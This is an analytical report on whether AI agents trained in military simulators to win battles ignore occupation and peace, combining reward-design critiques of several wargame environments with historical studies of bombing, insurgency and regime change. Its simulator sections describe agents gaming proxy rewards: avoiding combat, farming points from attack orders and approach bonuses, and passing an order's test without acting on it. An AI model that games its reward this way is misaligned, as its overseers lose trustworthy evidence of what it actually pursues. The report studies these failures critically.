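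The designers report that the −1 for losing often made agents avoid combat altogether. The rule that a tie at the step limit counts as a loss is meant to discourage this. It is sensible in research on fighting, since a team that hides for the whole episode has learned little. As a lesson about war it is more doubtful, because a weaker force can sometimes do well by refusing battle and outlasting its enemy, and many insurgents have done so. The scripted opponents don't hide either. By default they look for the trained team and approach it. Running this simulation past the victory would not produce an insurgency, because the enemy's units have no means of starting one. (In fairness, the designers say that *TABX* is not a model of real combat and discourage anyone from treating its results as evidence about military capability.)

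Leenders and colleagues reward the agent for ordering attacks on squares that hold enemy units, whether or not the attacks do any damage. Seventeen such orders earn 10.2 points, slightly more than winning the game. Discounting makes a distant win count for even less. At their discount factor of 0.99, a win 280 steps away is worth 0.6 points now, the same as one attack order. They acknowledge that these intermediate rewards may not rank policies in the same order as the win rate would. Their agent still won more than 90 percent of decisive games against 11 of 12 opponents, so the bias did little visible harm to its fighting.

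The same bias could do more harm in a longer simulation. If a designer let the game continue after the enemy's main force collapsed but didn't change the reward, an occupation that kept producing enemies to attack would earn more reward than a quiet one. The agent could then learn to benefit from insurgencies, which an agent trained only up to victory ignores.

A simpler agent, which the same team trained for comparison, illustrates how an ending rule shapes strategy. Against the winner of a 2024 MicroRTS competition, it trained fewer than two soldiers per game. In 99 of 100 games, its workers destroyed the enemy's barracks at step 405 and its base at step 425, which ended the game. With so few soldiers, it would have been poorly placed to hold anything afterward, but the rules didn't require it to. Against a stronger opponent, the same approach lost 98 of 100 games.

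The rewards in *AGAMOTTO* went wrong in a different way. Destroying the enemy squad earns 5 points, plus 0.45 for each soldier killed, for a total of about 9.5. The friendly squad also earns 0.002 for every decision that brings it closer to the enemy. Over 5,000 decisions that could add up to 10 points, so an agent could in principle earn more by approaching the enemy than by defeating it. In training, the baseline agent averaged 7.75 points over the second half of its episodes without killing or losing anyone. The paper attributes the failure to the agent settling too early on routes that were only locally optimal. The reward for approaching also seems to have contributed, although no experiment isolated its effect.

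These cases complicate premise 1 a little. The designers reward the agents for a good deal of military activity as well as for the military result, because a single reward at the end is hard to learn from. An agent can learn to pursue the activity even when it does nothing for the result. Neither kind of reward trains the agent to consider what the war was for.

### Holding a city without staying in it

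Atlatl, the Naval Postgraduate School's simulation, comes closest of the five to rewarding what happens after a city falls. In the version used for *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach*, the game runs for 40 phases, long enough for a unit to cross the board and come back, and capturing the city does not end it. A lone city earns 24 points per phase for the side that controls it, so the agent must hold the city to keep earning them. Damage to an enemy unit earns up to 100 points, at which point the unit is destroyed. Holding the city for all 40 phases would earn 960 points, more than the 900 for destroying nine enemy units.

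But control means very little in Atlatl. A side gains control of a city by moving a unit into it and keeps control after the unit leaves, until an enemy unit moves in. An army can therefore march straight through and collect 24 points a phase with no troops in the city. The law of occupation, as described earlier, requires that an army be able to exercise its authority over the place. Black and Darken describe holding urban areas in the simulation as a surrogate for all operations to seize and hold ground, which is a lot for such a simple rule to represent.

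The scoring also favors speed. Taking the city ten phases sooner earns another 240 points, enough to make up for losing two units in the game score. The training reward discourages losses somewhat more, because it shrinks as the force loses strength. But it never falls below zero, so in any one decision period a manager that suffers far more damage than it inflicts gets the same reward as one that achieves nothing.

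The agent also could not learn about a population from what it observes, because none of the 17 layers of information it receives about the board describes the people who live in the cities. The layers cover the units and their health, the terrain, the objectives of other friendly groups, the side that last passed through each city, the current phase and the score.

A fixed last turn caused trouble here, much as it did in the experiments by Pardo and colleagues. *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach* adds 25 points at the end of the game, and according to the paper this discourages units from moving into the enemy's range on the last turn. The published formula adds the bonus regardless of how the game has gone, so it isn't obvious why the bonus would have that effect.

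### When it is reasonable to stop early

Most of these environments train agents for jobs that end when the fighting ends. *AGAMOTTO* is for a squad leader with a few hours to plan, and it simulates an "attack to destroy", an army term for making an enemy force ineffective, usually by reducing its numbers. Someone higher up decides who will govern the village afterward. Simulating years of occupation to teach ten soldiers how to approach a village would waste computing time and probably make the approach harder to learn.

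The same goes for Sun and Tan's jets, which make a decision every 0.4 seconds in an engagement that is over within minutes. Even there, the implemented rewards cover altitude, speed, missile use and survival, but not fuel for the flight home. A designer could add that fairly easily, since users can set the weight of each reward separately and the simulator already models the aircraft's flight in detail. Adding the politics of an occupied country would be harder.

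The table supports premise 1 as a description of tactical research, where the premise is least worrying. The argument needs the premise to hold for an AI strategist, and none of the five is one, although some of the terms used might suggest otherwise. *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach* calls its learned decisions "strategic", meaning choices such as where to fight, when to mass forces and when to avoid contact, on a board of 100 hexagons. The "strategist" that Leenders and colleagues trained selects orders about the economy, the mix of troops, their posture and the use of workers. In evaluation it left the army on the defensive in every game, and a fixed set of orders chosen for each opponent did about as well.

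That work does give reason for caution about adding a political objective as one more order. The researchers gave each order a measurable test of success and trained the agent to pass it about 80 percent of the time. The agent passed the test for the order to take the offensive 79 percent of the time. They then froze the agent and issued that order in some games and a defensive one in others. Compared with the defensive order, the offensive order moved the army by −0.006 on a scale from 0 at its own base to 1 at the enemy's, or practically not at all. The agent had passed the test mostly in situations where it was easy to pass. An agent could likewise meet the target for an order to "secure the population" while behaving exactly as it would have without the order.

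Tactical agents could also become part of a campaign planner. Black and Darken proposed a hierarchy in which a commander sets goals for managers, which set goals for the operators that control individual units, and each level can train toward different goals. The hierarchy makes large problems more manageable, but a commander trained to leave a town intact could have to rely on operators that were never rewarded for sparing one. Nobody has tested that combination in the work described here, but it could let tactical rewards affect the campaign even if the commander's own reward is a good one.

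### Simulators with politics in them

In *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence*, Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues (2021) describe how the US Army Research Laboratory used the commercial game StarCraft II and a military simulator called OpSim to train an "artificial commander" to direct a blue force against a red one. They report that it significantly outperformed both human players and a baseline derived from doctrine, without any expert knowledge programmed in.

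Their list of simulator requirements is probably more informative about premise 1 than any single reward. Software should be able to read the state of the game and issue orders, and the simulator should run faster than real time, run in many copies at once and vary its starting conditions. It should also reproduce combat realistically, including terrain, mobility, visibility, communications, weapon range, damage and rate of fire. A simulator could meet all these requirements without including any civilians. The need for speed is also a reason to leave out the aftermath, because such learning algorithms often need millions of steps and an occupation lasts for years.

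Some military simulations do include politics. Goecks and colleagues also describe COMPOEX, a program that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran in the late 2000s. It linked simulations of political, economic and social effects to help senior military and civilian leaders plan large campaigns. This is much closer to what the critics of victory-only training want, but COMPOEX was a tool for people to consult, and by Goecks and colleagues' account, learning agents did not train in it.

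They also explain why they turned away from programs of that generation. Each needed a rigid, precise description of the problem, and adding a new weapon or tactic by hand was slow and expensive. They wanted a system that would learn from experience instead. The complaint is reasonable, but somebody still has to build the world in which the system learns. If the builders choose a fast combat game because it is available, they lose the politics that the older tools had included at such expense.

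Freeciv, an open-source game of empire building, offers another counterexample. *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach* cites earlier research that applied reinforcement learning to it. The game has citizens, forms of government and treaties, and a city can fall into disorder if enough of its citizens are unhappy. An agent that plays a full game therefore has some incentive to keep order in a conquered city until the game ends. The game's politics is crude, but the research shows that reinforcement learning can be used in simulations that include civilians.

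*AGAMOTTO* mentions Thunderforge, a Pentagon project that supports real campaign planning for whole theaters of war. It relies on large language models, so premise 1 applies to it only if a combat score also shaped or selected its plans. A military could have trained a campaign-level agent in a simulator without saying so publicly. The evidence here supports premise 1 well for small tactical environments, but extending it to campaign strategists is extrapolation.

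The researchers who build the small tools mostly intend to scale them up. Black and Darken planned to move their framework into a more detailed combat simulation, and their list of research areas included rewards designed for long-term planning. If they or others succeed, the larger systems could easily keep the same scoring rules. But scaling has gone badly so far. In *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach*, agents that controlled individual units on the 10 × 10 board averaged −603 points, compared with about −1 for a simple script. A learned manager with scripted subordinates did much better, at 490. The *AGAMOTTO* prototype could not reliably win a fight between two squads. These results suggest that a pure reinforcement learner able to plan a national campaign is some way off, and a ministry that wanted an AI strategist soon would more likely buy one built around a language model.

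### Human wargames that ended too soon

Programs have a technical reason to stop, since the simulation resets when an episode ends. That reason doesn't apply to traditional wargames, in which people sit around maps and argue over what would happen next, and could continue to the occupation if they wished. Yet an editorial in the Fall 2000 issue of *Aerospace Power Journal*, the US Air Force's professional journal, complained that such games tend to trail off before they reach the end state, so the problem predates the current interest in training AI on simulated wars. The likely reasons are that games last a fixed number of days, senior officers have other appointments, and umpires have better tables for tank battles than for the behavior of a city council.

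Two and a half years after that editorial, the United States invaded Iraq. Matthew Caffrey, a historian of wargaming, says that in the games before the invasion, the players representing Iraq kept fighting after they lost Baghdad. American planners therefore expected more conventional combat, he says, and when Baghdad fell, the units in the deployment pipeline were heavy combat forces rather than troops suited to an occupation.

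This differs slightly from the failure in premise 1, because the games continued past the capture of the capital. But they modeled the wrong kind of war after it, so they prepared the army for more of the fighting it had just done. A simulator that keeps running after victory could have the same flaw. If its defeated side can only fight on with tanks, for example, the agent will learn to bring more tanks.

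Caffrey's account can explain only part of the shortage. The Bush administration wanted a small invasion force for other reasons, and in April 2003 the Pentagon cancelled the deployment of the 1st Cavalry Division, one of the heavy units due to follow. Armored troops can also patrol streets if they have enough people and some training. Still, it takes weeks or months to prepare, load and ship a division, so an assumption made in a game can determine which troops are available long after it has proved wrong.

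### Desert Crossing

One American exercise did play out the aftermath of Saddam Hussein's rule, nearly four years before the invasion. In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days. General Anthony Zinni, who led US Central Command, the military headquarters for the Middle East, worried afterwards that the regime might collapse and that nobody had a plan for the country if it did. In late June 1999 his command held a three-day seminar game called Desert Crossing. About 70 people from the armed forces, the diplomatic service and the intelligence agencies took part.

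The participants worked on what the United States would face once Saddam had gone, and did not have to work out how to defeat the Iraqi army. They assumed that around 400,000 troops would be needed to keep order, seal the borders and meet other security needs. That was more than twice the number of American troops in Iraq in the months after the invasion. They did not expect even a force that size to guarantee success.

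Their report warned that a change of regime would not by itself bring stability. Rival groups might fight for power, the country might split along religious or ethnic lines, and its neighbors might interfere. Even after order returned, a new government could struggle, especially if Iraqis or other states in the region saw it as weak or as a puppet. American intervention might inflame hostility in Iran. The participants also thought the United States knew too little about the Iraqi opposition in exile to rely on it, and some doubted that any Arab government would welcome an American presence long enough to establish a democracy. They wanted the American government to start early on a joint political and military plan.

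Much of this reads like a description of Iraq after 2003. The resemblance calls for some caution, because a seminar that lists many dangers will usually include some that come to pass. The participants were not assigning probabilities, and they were considering several ways the regime might fall. But the dangers they identified were specific enough to plan against, and the recommendation to begin planning early did not depend on which dangers turned out to be real.

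One account of why the exercise had so little effect is that the government forgot it. Zinni, who left Central Command in 2000, later recalled contacting his old headquarters before the invasion to suggest that the staff look again at Desert Crossing. They told him they had never heard of it. The other account is that planners considered the exercise and rejected it. Both could be true of different offices. Better records and handovers would address the first failure but not the second.

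### Plans that rested on good news

RAND's study *After Saddam* (2008), by Nora Bensahel, Olga Oliker and colleagues, gives some support to the view that forgetting to plan was not the main problem. RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the US government, found that several parts of the government had planned for postwar Iraq. The trouble lay in the assumptions these plans shared. Planners expected most Iraqis to welcome the invading troops, the ministries to keep working once their leaders had been removed, and Iraqi police and soldiers to help keep order. Much of the remaining effort went into preparing for humanitarian emergencies, such as large flows of refugees, that mostly did not occur.

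Senior officials did not seriously test these assumptions and had no adequate backup plan ready. When the ministries were looted and the police went home, the plans immediately lost much of their value. The office that was to run the civilian side of the occupation was created only in January 2003, about two months before the invasion, so it had little time to prepare a second set of plans.

A simulation can fail in the same way if its designers build the hopeful assumption into the rules. Suppose a captured city always has a working local administration the day after victory. The agent could then spend ten simulated years in occupied territory and never encounter the problem that made the real occupation so difficult. The episode's length would look like evidence that the designers had considered the aftermath carefully. A more useful check would be to have the administration survive in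 some runs but not others, and see whether the agent's preferred plan changes.

Desert Crossing offers a different lesson for premise 5, which concerns whether people would correct a short-sighted adviser. Simulating the aftermath did not cause anyone to act on it. Unlike a government, a learning agent whose reward includes a penalty for insurgency will have its policy changed by training, whether or not anybody reads a report. But the people it advises could still ignore the aftermath. An agent trained this way might recommend a slower plan with more troops and a lower chance of a quick victory. Officials who expect a warm welcome could reject that plan as too pessimistic, switch to a tool that scores only the battle, or ask the designers to change the assumptions until the faster plan comes out ahead.

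## How the conduct of a war affects occupation, insurgency and reconstruction

Premise 3 is true only if the way an army fights changes what follows, and the plan most likely to win is at least sometimes the one that leaves more trouble behind. Researchers have studied the first condition quite thoroughly. The second is much harder to study, because an army carries out only one plan per war and nobody sees what the others would have led to.

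Most of the good data comes from wars against insurgents, in which thousands of villages had different experiences in the same months. An army fighting insurgents faces much the same problem as an occupier, because it has to control people who may be helping its enemy. The results are therefore fairly informative about occupations but less so about invasions.

### Bombing in Vietnam

Armies tend to bomb places where the enemy is already strong. *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War* (Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas, 2011) found that American aircraft struck near hamlets fully controlled by the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents, about ten times as often as near hamlets fully controlled by the government. Bombed hamlets would therefore contain more insurgents than unbombed ones even if bombing had no effect.

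Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, got around this problem by using a rounding step in how the US military chose its targets. A computer combined the answers to 169 questions about each hamlet into a security score between 1 and 5, then rounded the score to a whole number before printing it. Air Force planners used the printed number as one of several factors when they allocated the week's bombing missions. A hamlet that scored 2.49 appeared as a 2 and one that scored 2.51 as a 3, although the two were practically identical. Hamlets just below a threshold were significantly more likely to be bombed, so comparing them with hamlets just above it comes close to an experiment.

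The table gives their estimates of what happened when a hamlet went from no bombing to the average amount in the sample.

| Outcome | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A local Viet Cong guerrilla squad exists | +27 |
| The Viet Cong's political branch is active | +25 |
| The Viet Cong attack local forces, officials or civilians | +9 |
| The local government collects taxes | −25 |
| Residents have access to a primary school | −16 |
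| Residents take part in noncommunist civic groups | −13 |

These effects are large. On average, 38 percent of villages had a guerrilla squad. The falls in taxation, schooling and civic life matter for reconstruction because the United States wanted to leave behind a South Vietnamese state that could survive without it.

Several checks support a causal reading. Hamlets on either side of a threshold were similar before they received their scores. During a pilot in 1969, the computer calculated scores but nobody sent them out, and the thresholds made no difference. Dell and Querubin found little sign that bombing simply pushed insurgents into neighboring hamlets. But the method applies only to hamlets near a threshold, in a war where the enemy lived among civilians. It can't show whether bombing helps to defeat a conventional army.

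The scoring system also compounded its own mistakes. When bombing damaged security in a hamlet, the hamlet's score fell the next quarter, which made further bombing more likely. A planner reading the printout would have seen the decline and sent more aircraft, unable to tell from the score that earlier bombing was partly responsible.

Kocher and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by following more than 10,000 hamlets through the second half of 1969. Of the hamlets that the Viet Cong fully controlled in July, 74 percent of those bombed in September were still under full Viet Cong control in December, compared with 51 percent of the rest. Bombed hamlets did worse from all five starting levels of control, though at two levels the difference could easily have been due to chance. The result held when they accounted for who controlled the surrounding district and how heavily aircraft had bombed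 each place in earlier years.

This is weaker evidence about cause, because bombing may have been a sign that the government was about to lose a hamlet anyway. Kocher and colleagues tried to address this by using earlier insurgent activity to predict where bombs would fall. Dell and Querubin object that earlier activity probably affects later activity directly, in which case the method can't isolate the effect of bombing. The objection seems right, but Dell and Querubin's own study, which doesn't have this flaw, found an effect in the same direction.

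Bombing can help the side it targets. Kocher and colleagues emphasize that bombs hit Viet Cong supporters and neighbors who want nothing to do with the war alike, so staying neutral offers little safety and joining the insurgents may offer more. Dell and Querubin add grief and anger as reasons, and describe how inaccurate the weapons were. Half the bombs from one common aircraft, the F-105, landed more than 447 feet from the target.

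### Two ways of fighting the same war

The US Army and the US Marine Corps ran neighboring military regions in South Vietnam. The Army relied on heavy firepower and large raids, while the Marines put small units in villages to work with local forces and built schools, roads and markets. Dell and Querubin compared hamlets close to the boundary between the regions. On the Marine side, the Viet Cong attacked less and were less likely to be present, and residents thought better of both the United States and their own government.

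The two services could have differed in other ways that mattered, so this comparison is less secure than the one based on rounding. But it is more relevant to premise 3 because it compares whole approaches to a war, while the rounding study compares different amounts of a single weapon.

The Army preferred to measure progress by the number of enemy dead, days of large-scale operations, ammunition expended and the ratio of American to enemy deaths. The Air Force counted sorties and tons of bombs. These measures closely resemble the rewards for damage and attack orders in the simulators described earlier, and they seem to have distorted behavior in a similar way. In 1970 the Army's general counsel looked into whether the body count encouraged troops to break the rules that protected civilians, and found "a certain inescapable logic" in the accusation.

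This evidence doesn't quite show that the surest way to win leaves a worse peace. In Vietnam, heavy bombing of villages harmed the military effort as well as the political one. An agent trained only to win would have learned to bomb less if its simulator had modeled villagers properly. Winning conflicts with a good peace when the harm comes too late to affect the war's result, as it might in a three-week invasion.

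### Civilian deaths in Iraq

The speed at which the harm arrives therefore matters. Condra and Shapiro (2012), in *Who Takes the Blame?*, studied weekly civilian deaths and insurgent attacks in Iraq's 104 districts from February 2004 to February 2009. They reasoned that, after accounting for how violent a district has been, whether a stray round kills a bystander is largely a matter of luck. The data fit this fairly well. The number of insurgent attacks in a week had a correlation of 0.95 with the previous week's number, but the correlation for civilians killed by the American-led Coalition was only 0.04.

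They then compared weeks in districts with similar recent histories of violence. Each civilian whom the Coalition killed predicted 0.16 more insurgent attacks per 100,000 residents in the following week. The median incident killed two people, and the average district had about 277,000 residents, so one such incident predicted

$$2 \times 0.16 \times 2.77 \approx 0.9$$

extra attacks. The increase lasted two to five weeks.

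The direction of this effect is much better established than its size. Condra and Shapiro also ran a regression on week-to-week changes across the whole country, which gave an estimate of 0.0027 extra attacks per death, about one-sixtieth of the other estimate. At that rate, a typical incident would add 0.015 attacks. They note that the two methods use different samples, but anyone adding this effect to a simulator would still have to choose between a serious consequence and one that a planner could almost ignore.

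The most likely explanation is that residents, who often know who the insurgents are, gave the Coalition less of the information it needed after it killed civilians. Shaver and Shapiro (2016), in *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing*, used declassified records of tips to Coalition forces and found that fewer tips came in after government forces accidentally killed civilians. The types of attack in Condra and Shapiro's data fit this explanation. After Coalition killings, insurgents carried out more shootings and planted more roadside bombs, which a neighbor might see and report. They made fewer attacks with rockets and similar weapons, which they can fire from a distance. When insurgents killed civilians, attacks on the Coalition tended to fall, although the evidence for this is weaker.

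Some of the variation within Iraq is hard to interpret. The effect came from the more urban districts, with none in rural ones. In the regression, the effect was clear only in districts with a mixed population, but in the comparison of similar histories it was larger in Sunni areas.

In Afghanistan, the effect of civilian casualties on insurgent attacks appears to have lasted longer than five weeks. If it had faded that quickly, the civilian deaths in a short invasion would matter little to an insurgency a year later. RFE/RL, the US-funded broadcaster, reported Shapiro's estimate that avoiding two incidents with civilian casualties meant one fewer attack in an average Afghan district over the next six weeks. Dell and Querubin cite an earlier paper by a team that included Condra and Shapiro, which found an association lasting between six weeks and six months in Afghanistan but none in Iraq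 over the same periods.

Weekly comparisons also can't show whether deaths in the first month of an occupation help an insurgency to form, because they compare districts in a country that already has one. Condra and Shapiro don't examine long-run effects, and they allow that actions that cause more attacks now might lead to a better outcome later, for example by bringing about a settlement.

### When shelling was followed by fewer attacks

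Russian shelling in Chechnya seems to have had the opposite effect. Lyall (2009), in *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, studied 73 settlements that Russian artillery hit between 2000 and 2005 and 74 that were within range but were not hit. One of the two Russian bases had a doctrine of firing at random intervals to make it dangerous for rebels to move around. Lyall attributes most of the shelling from the other base to drunkenness and accidents. If he is right, where the shells fell had little to do with how strong the rebels were in a given village.

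He matched each of 159 strikes with a similar village that the Russians had not shelled, and counted rebel attacks in the 90 days before and after. In the shelled villages the average fell from 2.11 attacks to 1.50. In the others it fell from 2.15 to 2.05. Compared with the villages that were not shelled, the shelled villages had about half an attack fewer per strike, a reduction of 24 percent. Attacks fell more after strikes that killed people than after strikes that did not. The shelling in the study killed at least 265 people and wounded 368.

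Lyall's explanation is that shelling shows villagers that the rebels can't protect them and that having rebels nearby puts them in danger. Villagers may then press the rebels to stop fighting, or side with the government.

Part of the disagreement with the Vietnam research comes from what each study measured. Kocher and colleagues measured who controlled each village, because a village may have few attacks when the government controls it, but also when rebels do and so have no reason to attack. They also suggest that Chechen rebels, organized village by village, were more exposed to pressure from their neighbors than the Viet Cong, who had a party hierarchy and outside help. A more basic criticism, published on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, is that the Russian firing pattern was probably not truly random. Lyall found that population, terrain, poverty and other features barely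 predicted the strikes, which partly answers this criticism.

His 90-day window is a larger limitation for this report. He acknowledges that it could overstate the benefit if grievances build up slowly. Inkstick's *A Desert Called Peace Part II* describes research by Yuri Zhukov that followed Chechnya until 2012 and checked the pattern against 71 other countries. According to Zhukov, a government that uses some repression but not enough ends up worst off, because it has lost the population's acceptance while the rebels can still escalate. That might explain why some results conflict, since studies of moderate violence would then find different effects from studies of extreme violence.

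If Lyall's result is correct and the effect lasts, brutal methods could make victory more likely and the country quieter afterward. Premise 3 would then fail for anyone who judged a peace by the number of attacks, though few governments would say they use that measure. A good aftermath therefore has to be defined carefully, because an agent rewarded only for fewer attacks could learn to shell villages.

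### What money can repair

Premise 3 would also matter little if spending after the war could make up for what the campaign had done. The United States spent at least $29 billion on reconstruction in Iraq between March 2003 and December 2007. *Can Hearts and Minds Be Bought?* (Berman, Shapiro and Felter, 2011) reports that districts that received more money generally had more violence. Officials sent money to places where they expected trouble, so this pattern doesn't mean that the money caused the violence.

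Berman and colleagues focused on $2.9 billion in smaller projects, most of it from a fund that let military commanders pay for local needs. After adjusting for the tendency to spend in violent places, they found that this money reduced attacks, mainly through small projects and from 2007 on, but they found little evidence that other reconstruction spending did. In *Are Iraqi hearts and minds being bought?*, Blattman quotes an estimate from an early version of their paper that each dollar per resident predicted 1.9 fewer violent incidents per 100,000 people. In a district of 277,000 people, that would be about five fewer incidents for $277,000.

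The same fund achieved much less in Afghanistan, where Child's *Hearts and minds cannot be bought* found that its spending from 2005 to 2009 had no discernible effect on violence. Security may explain some of the difference. In Iraq, the fund's results improved in 2007, when the United States also sent more troops and changed its tactics. Dell and Querubin cite a randomized experiment with Afghanistan's largest development program, in which villagers' attitudes and safety improved only in regions that were already relatively secure. They also cite research showing that insurgents may sabotage aid projects that threaten their support.

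So money seems to work best where an army has already established some order, and less well after a campaign that leaves disorder behind. Physical damage is easier to undo. Dell and Querubin cite a study by Miguel and Roland that found American bombing had no lasting effect on poverty in Vietnamese districts. Davis and Weinstein's *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002) found that most bombed Japanese cities had returned to their former place among the country's cities within about 15 years. But that is longer than most occupations last, and a planner who considered only buildings might overlook what their residents went through and conclude that the aftermath needs no planning.

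### Overthrowing a government

Village studies compare places under the same government, so they can't show what happens when a campaign removes that government. Researchers have to compare countries to study that, and countries are fewer and differ in far more ways.

*Forced to Be Free?* (Downes and Monten, 2013) examines 70 cases from the twentieth century in which outsiders replaced a country's rulers. It concludes that the intervening state's efforts, such as sponsoring elections, were not enough to produce democracy. Success depended on conditions in the target country: a fairly high level of economic development, a fairly homogeneous society and earlier experience of representative government. An attacker can't change any of these during a campaign. If these conditions alone determined the outcome, all plans for invading a given country would lead to much the same peace, and premise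 3 would be wrong.

Downes's later book, *Catastrophic Success* (2021), covers two centuries of regime change and allows that the conduct of the campaign may matter more to what follows. He finds that overthrowing a foreign government raises the risk of civil war and of the new leader's violent removal, and does not make later conflict between the two states less likely. One main reason is that a new leader has to please both the foreign sponsor and the local population, who usually want different things. The other is that toppling a government sometimes causes its army to fall apart, sending thousands of armed men into the countryside, where they may start an insurgency.

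The leader's divided loyalties would be a problem however the invader had won, but a campaign plan can make the army's collapse more or less likely. The causal evidence is weaker here than in the village studies, because countries that lose their governments to foreign invasion are often already unstable. Statistical adjustments can only partly separate the effect of the overthrow from that of the earlier instability.

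David Edelstein's *Occupational Hazards* (2008) counts more failures than successes among 26 past occupations since 1815. Occupiers usually need a long time to achieve their aims, but the longer they stay, the more the population resents them and the more their own public wants to leave. Edelstein argues that an occupation has better prospects if both sides fear the same outside threat, if the occupier credibly promises to leave, and if the population recognizes that it needs the occupier's help. He thinks people are more likely to recognize this when war has devastated their country. On that view, a more destructive campaign could sometimes make the occupation easier.

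### Germany and Japan

A good peace can follow heavy bombing. The best-known successful occupations, those of West Germany and Japan, came after some of the heaviest bombing in history. Neither faced a serious insurgency, and both countries became stable democracies and allies of the countries that had bombed them.

It is hard to say whether bombing Germany and Japan helped the later occupations succeed. Both countries were industrialized, fairly homogeneous by the standards of Downes and Monten's other cases, and had held competitive elections within living memory. Both also soon had reason to fear the Soviet Union. These conditions would make success likely with or without the bombing. Total defeat also discredited the old leaders, and because it happened together with the burning of cities, their effects can't be separated. There is no closely similar country that wasn't bombed to compare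 them with.

How the two wars ended may be more useful to a planner than the tonnage. In August 1945 Emperor Hirohito told Japan's armed forces to lay down their arms, and millions obeyed. The Americans kept the emperor and governed through the existing Japanese ministries. At the end of that year they had roughly 350,000 troops in Japan, or about five for every thousand inhabitants. In Iraq in the summer of 2003 they had around 150,000, or about six per thousand. The occupation of Japan succeeded with fewer soldiers per head, with the help of a working state that told people to cooperate.

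Germany had no central government by the summer of 1945. But the United States had about 1.6 million soldiers there when the fighting stopped, alongside large British, French and Soviet armies, so anyone thinking of resistance faced overwhelming force in the crucial first months. The occupiers of Iraq in 2003 had neither an intact state nor an army of that size. Three cases can't prove that an occupier needs one or the other, but they suggest that destroying a government's authority is more dangerous for an invader with few troops.

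### The choices that belong to the campaign

The conditions that Downes and Monten identify and the outside threat that Edelstein describes exist before the war starts. A campaign planner can still influence at least four things: the choice of targets, the size of the force, the fate of the defeated army, and the damage to infrastructure. Each matters for premise 3 only if the choice that makes victory more likely also harms the peace.

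A larger army is usually both more likely to win and better able to keep order afterward. An agent rewarded for victory would therefore have no reason to prefer a small force unless its reward also favored speed or low cost, as some of the simulators' rewards do. But it could still choose a mix of troops poorly suited to occupation. An agent rewarded for taking the capital has no use for military police or engineers who repair water pumps, and would leave them behind if they took up space on ships that could carry tanks.

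Victory and peace conflict most directly over whether to break up the enemy's army. Before and during the invasion of Iraq, American aircraft dropped leaflets urging Iraqi soldiers to go home. Many did, which saved lives on both sides and helped the Americans reach Baghdad in three weeks. It also meant that no Iraqi army was in its barracks to help guard the city when it fell. In May the occupation authority formally dissolved the army and so gave up on recalling it as a body. That decision was political and the invasion's planners were not responsible for it, but their success in scattering the army had already made recalling it harder. An agent scored at the fall of Baghdad would do at least as well if a division deserted as if it surrendered in formation, and probably better, since prisoners need guards.

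The effects of target choice depend on the war. Heavy fire often protects the attacker's own soldiers and may slightly improve the chance of taking a defended city. If the campaign is short, the attacker loses tips from civilians and the insurgency gains recruits mostly after the result is settled. The studies of Vietnam and Iraq suggest that these harms are real, although the Iraqi estimates don't establish whether they are large. Lyall's results suggest that they do not occur everywhere.

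Sparing infrastructure during a war is sensible but achieves little without enough troops to protect it afterwards. In the 1991 Gulf War, bombing by the American-led coalition knocked out most of Iraq's electricity generation. In 2003 American planners largely spared the power stations because they expected to need them. But they lacked the troops to protect the stations, and looting, sabotage and years of neglect still left Baghdad short of power.

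### How often the surest plan leaves the worse peace

No study measures this. Measuring it would require estimates of both the chance of victory and the aftermath for several plans in each of many wars, and historians seldom have reliable figures for even one plan.

Victors rarely stay to govern, which puts a rough upper limit on how often the conduct of a war can affect an occupation. The Correlates of War project, a standard catalog of armed conflicts, lists 95 wars between states from 1816 to 2007. Edelstein's 26 occupations cover nearly the same period, and several of them followed the Second World War. Most wars between states therefore end without an occupation of the kind he studies. When an army pushes an invader back across a border and stops there, the way it fought can do much less damage afterward, though it may still leave an angry neighbor.

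In wars that end in occupation or regime change, the conflict between winning and securing the peace is probably common but often modest. Scattering the defeated army, using heavy fire in cities and leaving out troops who keep order can each make victory a little surer or quicker but make the peace less secure. The peace may survive all three in a rich, cohesive country that fears a more dangerous neighbor, but any one of them might be enough to start an insurgency where the state is weak and the society divided. An agent that gives the aftermath no weight would make the same choice in both countries.

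A campaign can't change some of the conditions an occupier will face, but a government may also ask its adviser which war to fight, or whether to fight at all, and that choice determines what those conditions are. Poor, divided countries with weak armies are usually easier to defeat than rich, cohesive ones, but they are also where Downes and Monten would expect an imposed democracy to fail. An adviser scored at victory would therefore tend to recommend the invasions that are easiest to win, and many of those would lead to the occupations least likely to succeed.

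## Peace settlements and reputation after a war

Most wars between states end without an occupation. Their aftermath consists mainly of the terms on which the fighting stopped and what other governments concluded from the war. Premise 3 could still hold for these wars if the surest way to win made the terms less likely to last, or made other governments trust the winner less. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on occupations, and some of it is evidence against it.

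### Who decides that a war is over

A simulated war can end when the program registers a victory, but a real war usually ends only when the losing side stops fighting. Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian officer whose *On War* appeared in 1832, defined war as an act of force to compel the enemy to do our will. He wrote that an attacker could destroy the enemy's army and occupy its territory without ending the war, because the government might not have asked for peace or the people might not have submitted. He did not consider even a peace treaty final, since the defeated state might treat its loss as a passing misfortune that later politics could put right. He also held that a government should give up its aim once the effort outweighs the aim's value, which can happen even while its side is winning battles.

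Fred Iklé, an American strategist, complained in *Every War Must End* (1971) that planners work out campaigns in great detail but give little thought to how a campaign would bring the enemy to make peace. One of his examples is the German navy's calculation, in the winter of 1916–17, that sinking 600,000 tons of shipping a month would force Britain to seek peace within five months. The submarines averaged more than that over the next five months, but Britain organized convoys and fought on, and the United States entered the war, partly because of the sinkings. The navy had predicted the tonnage well but misjudged how the two governments would respond. An agent rewarded for tonnage sunk would have scored highly over those five months despite that mistake.

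### Why a losing side may fight on

Political scientists often treat war as a form of bargaining. James Fearon's article "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995) starts from the fact that fighting destroys things both sides value, so some settlement should always leave both better off. Let a disputed province be worth 1 to each side, and let *p* be Blue's chance of taking all of it by force. War costs Blue $c_B$ and Red $c_R$. Both sides then prefer a peaceful division that gives Blue a share *x* if

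$$p - c_B \le x \le p + c_R$$

With *p* = 0.7 and costs of 0.1 each, any share for Blue between 0.6 and 0.8 is better for both than war.

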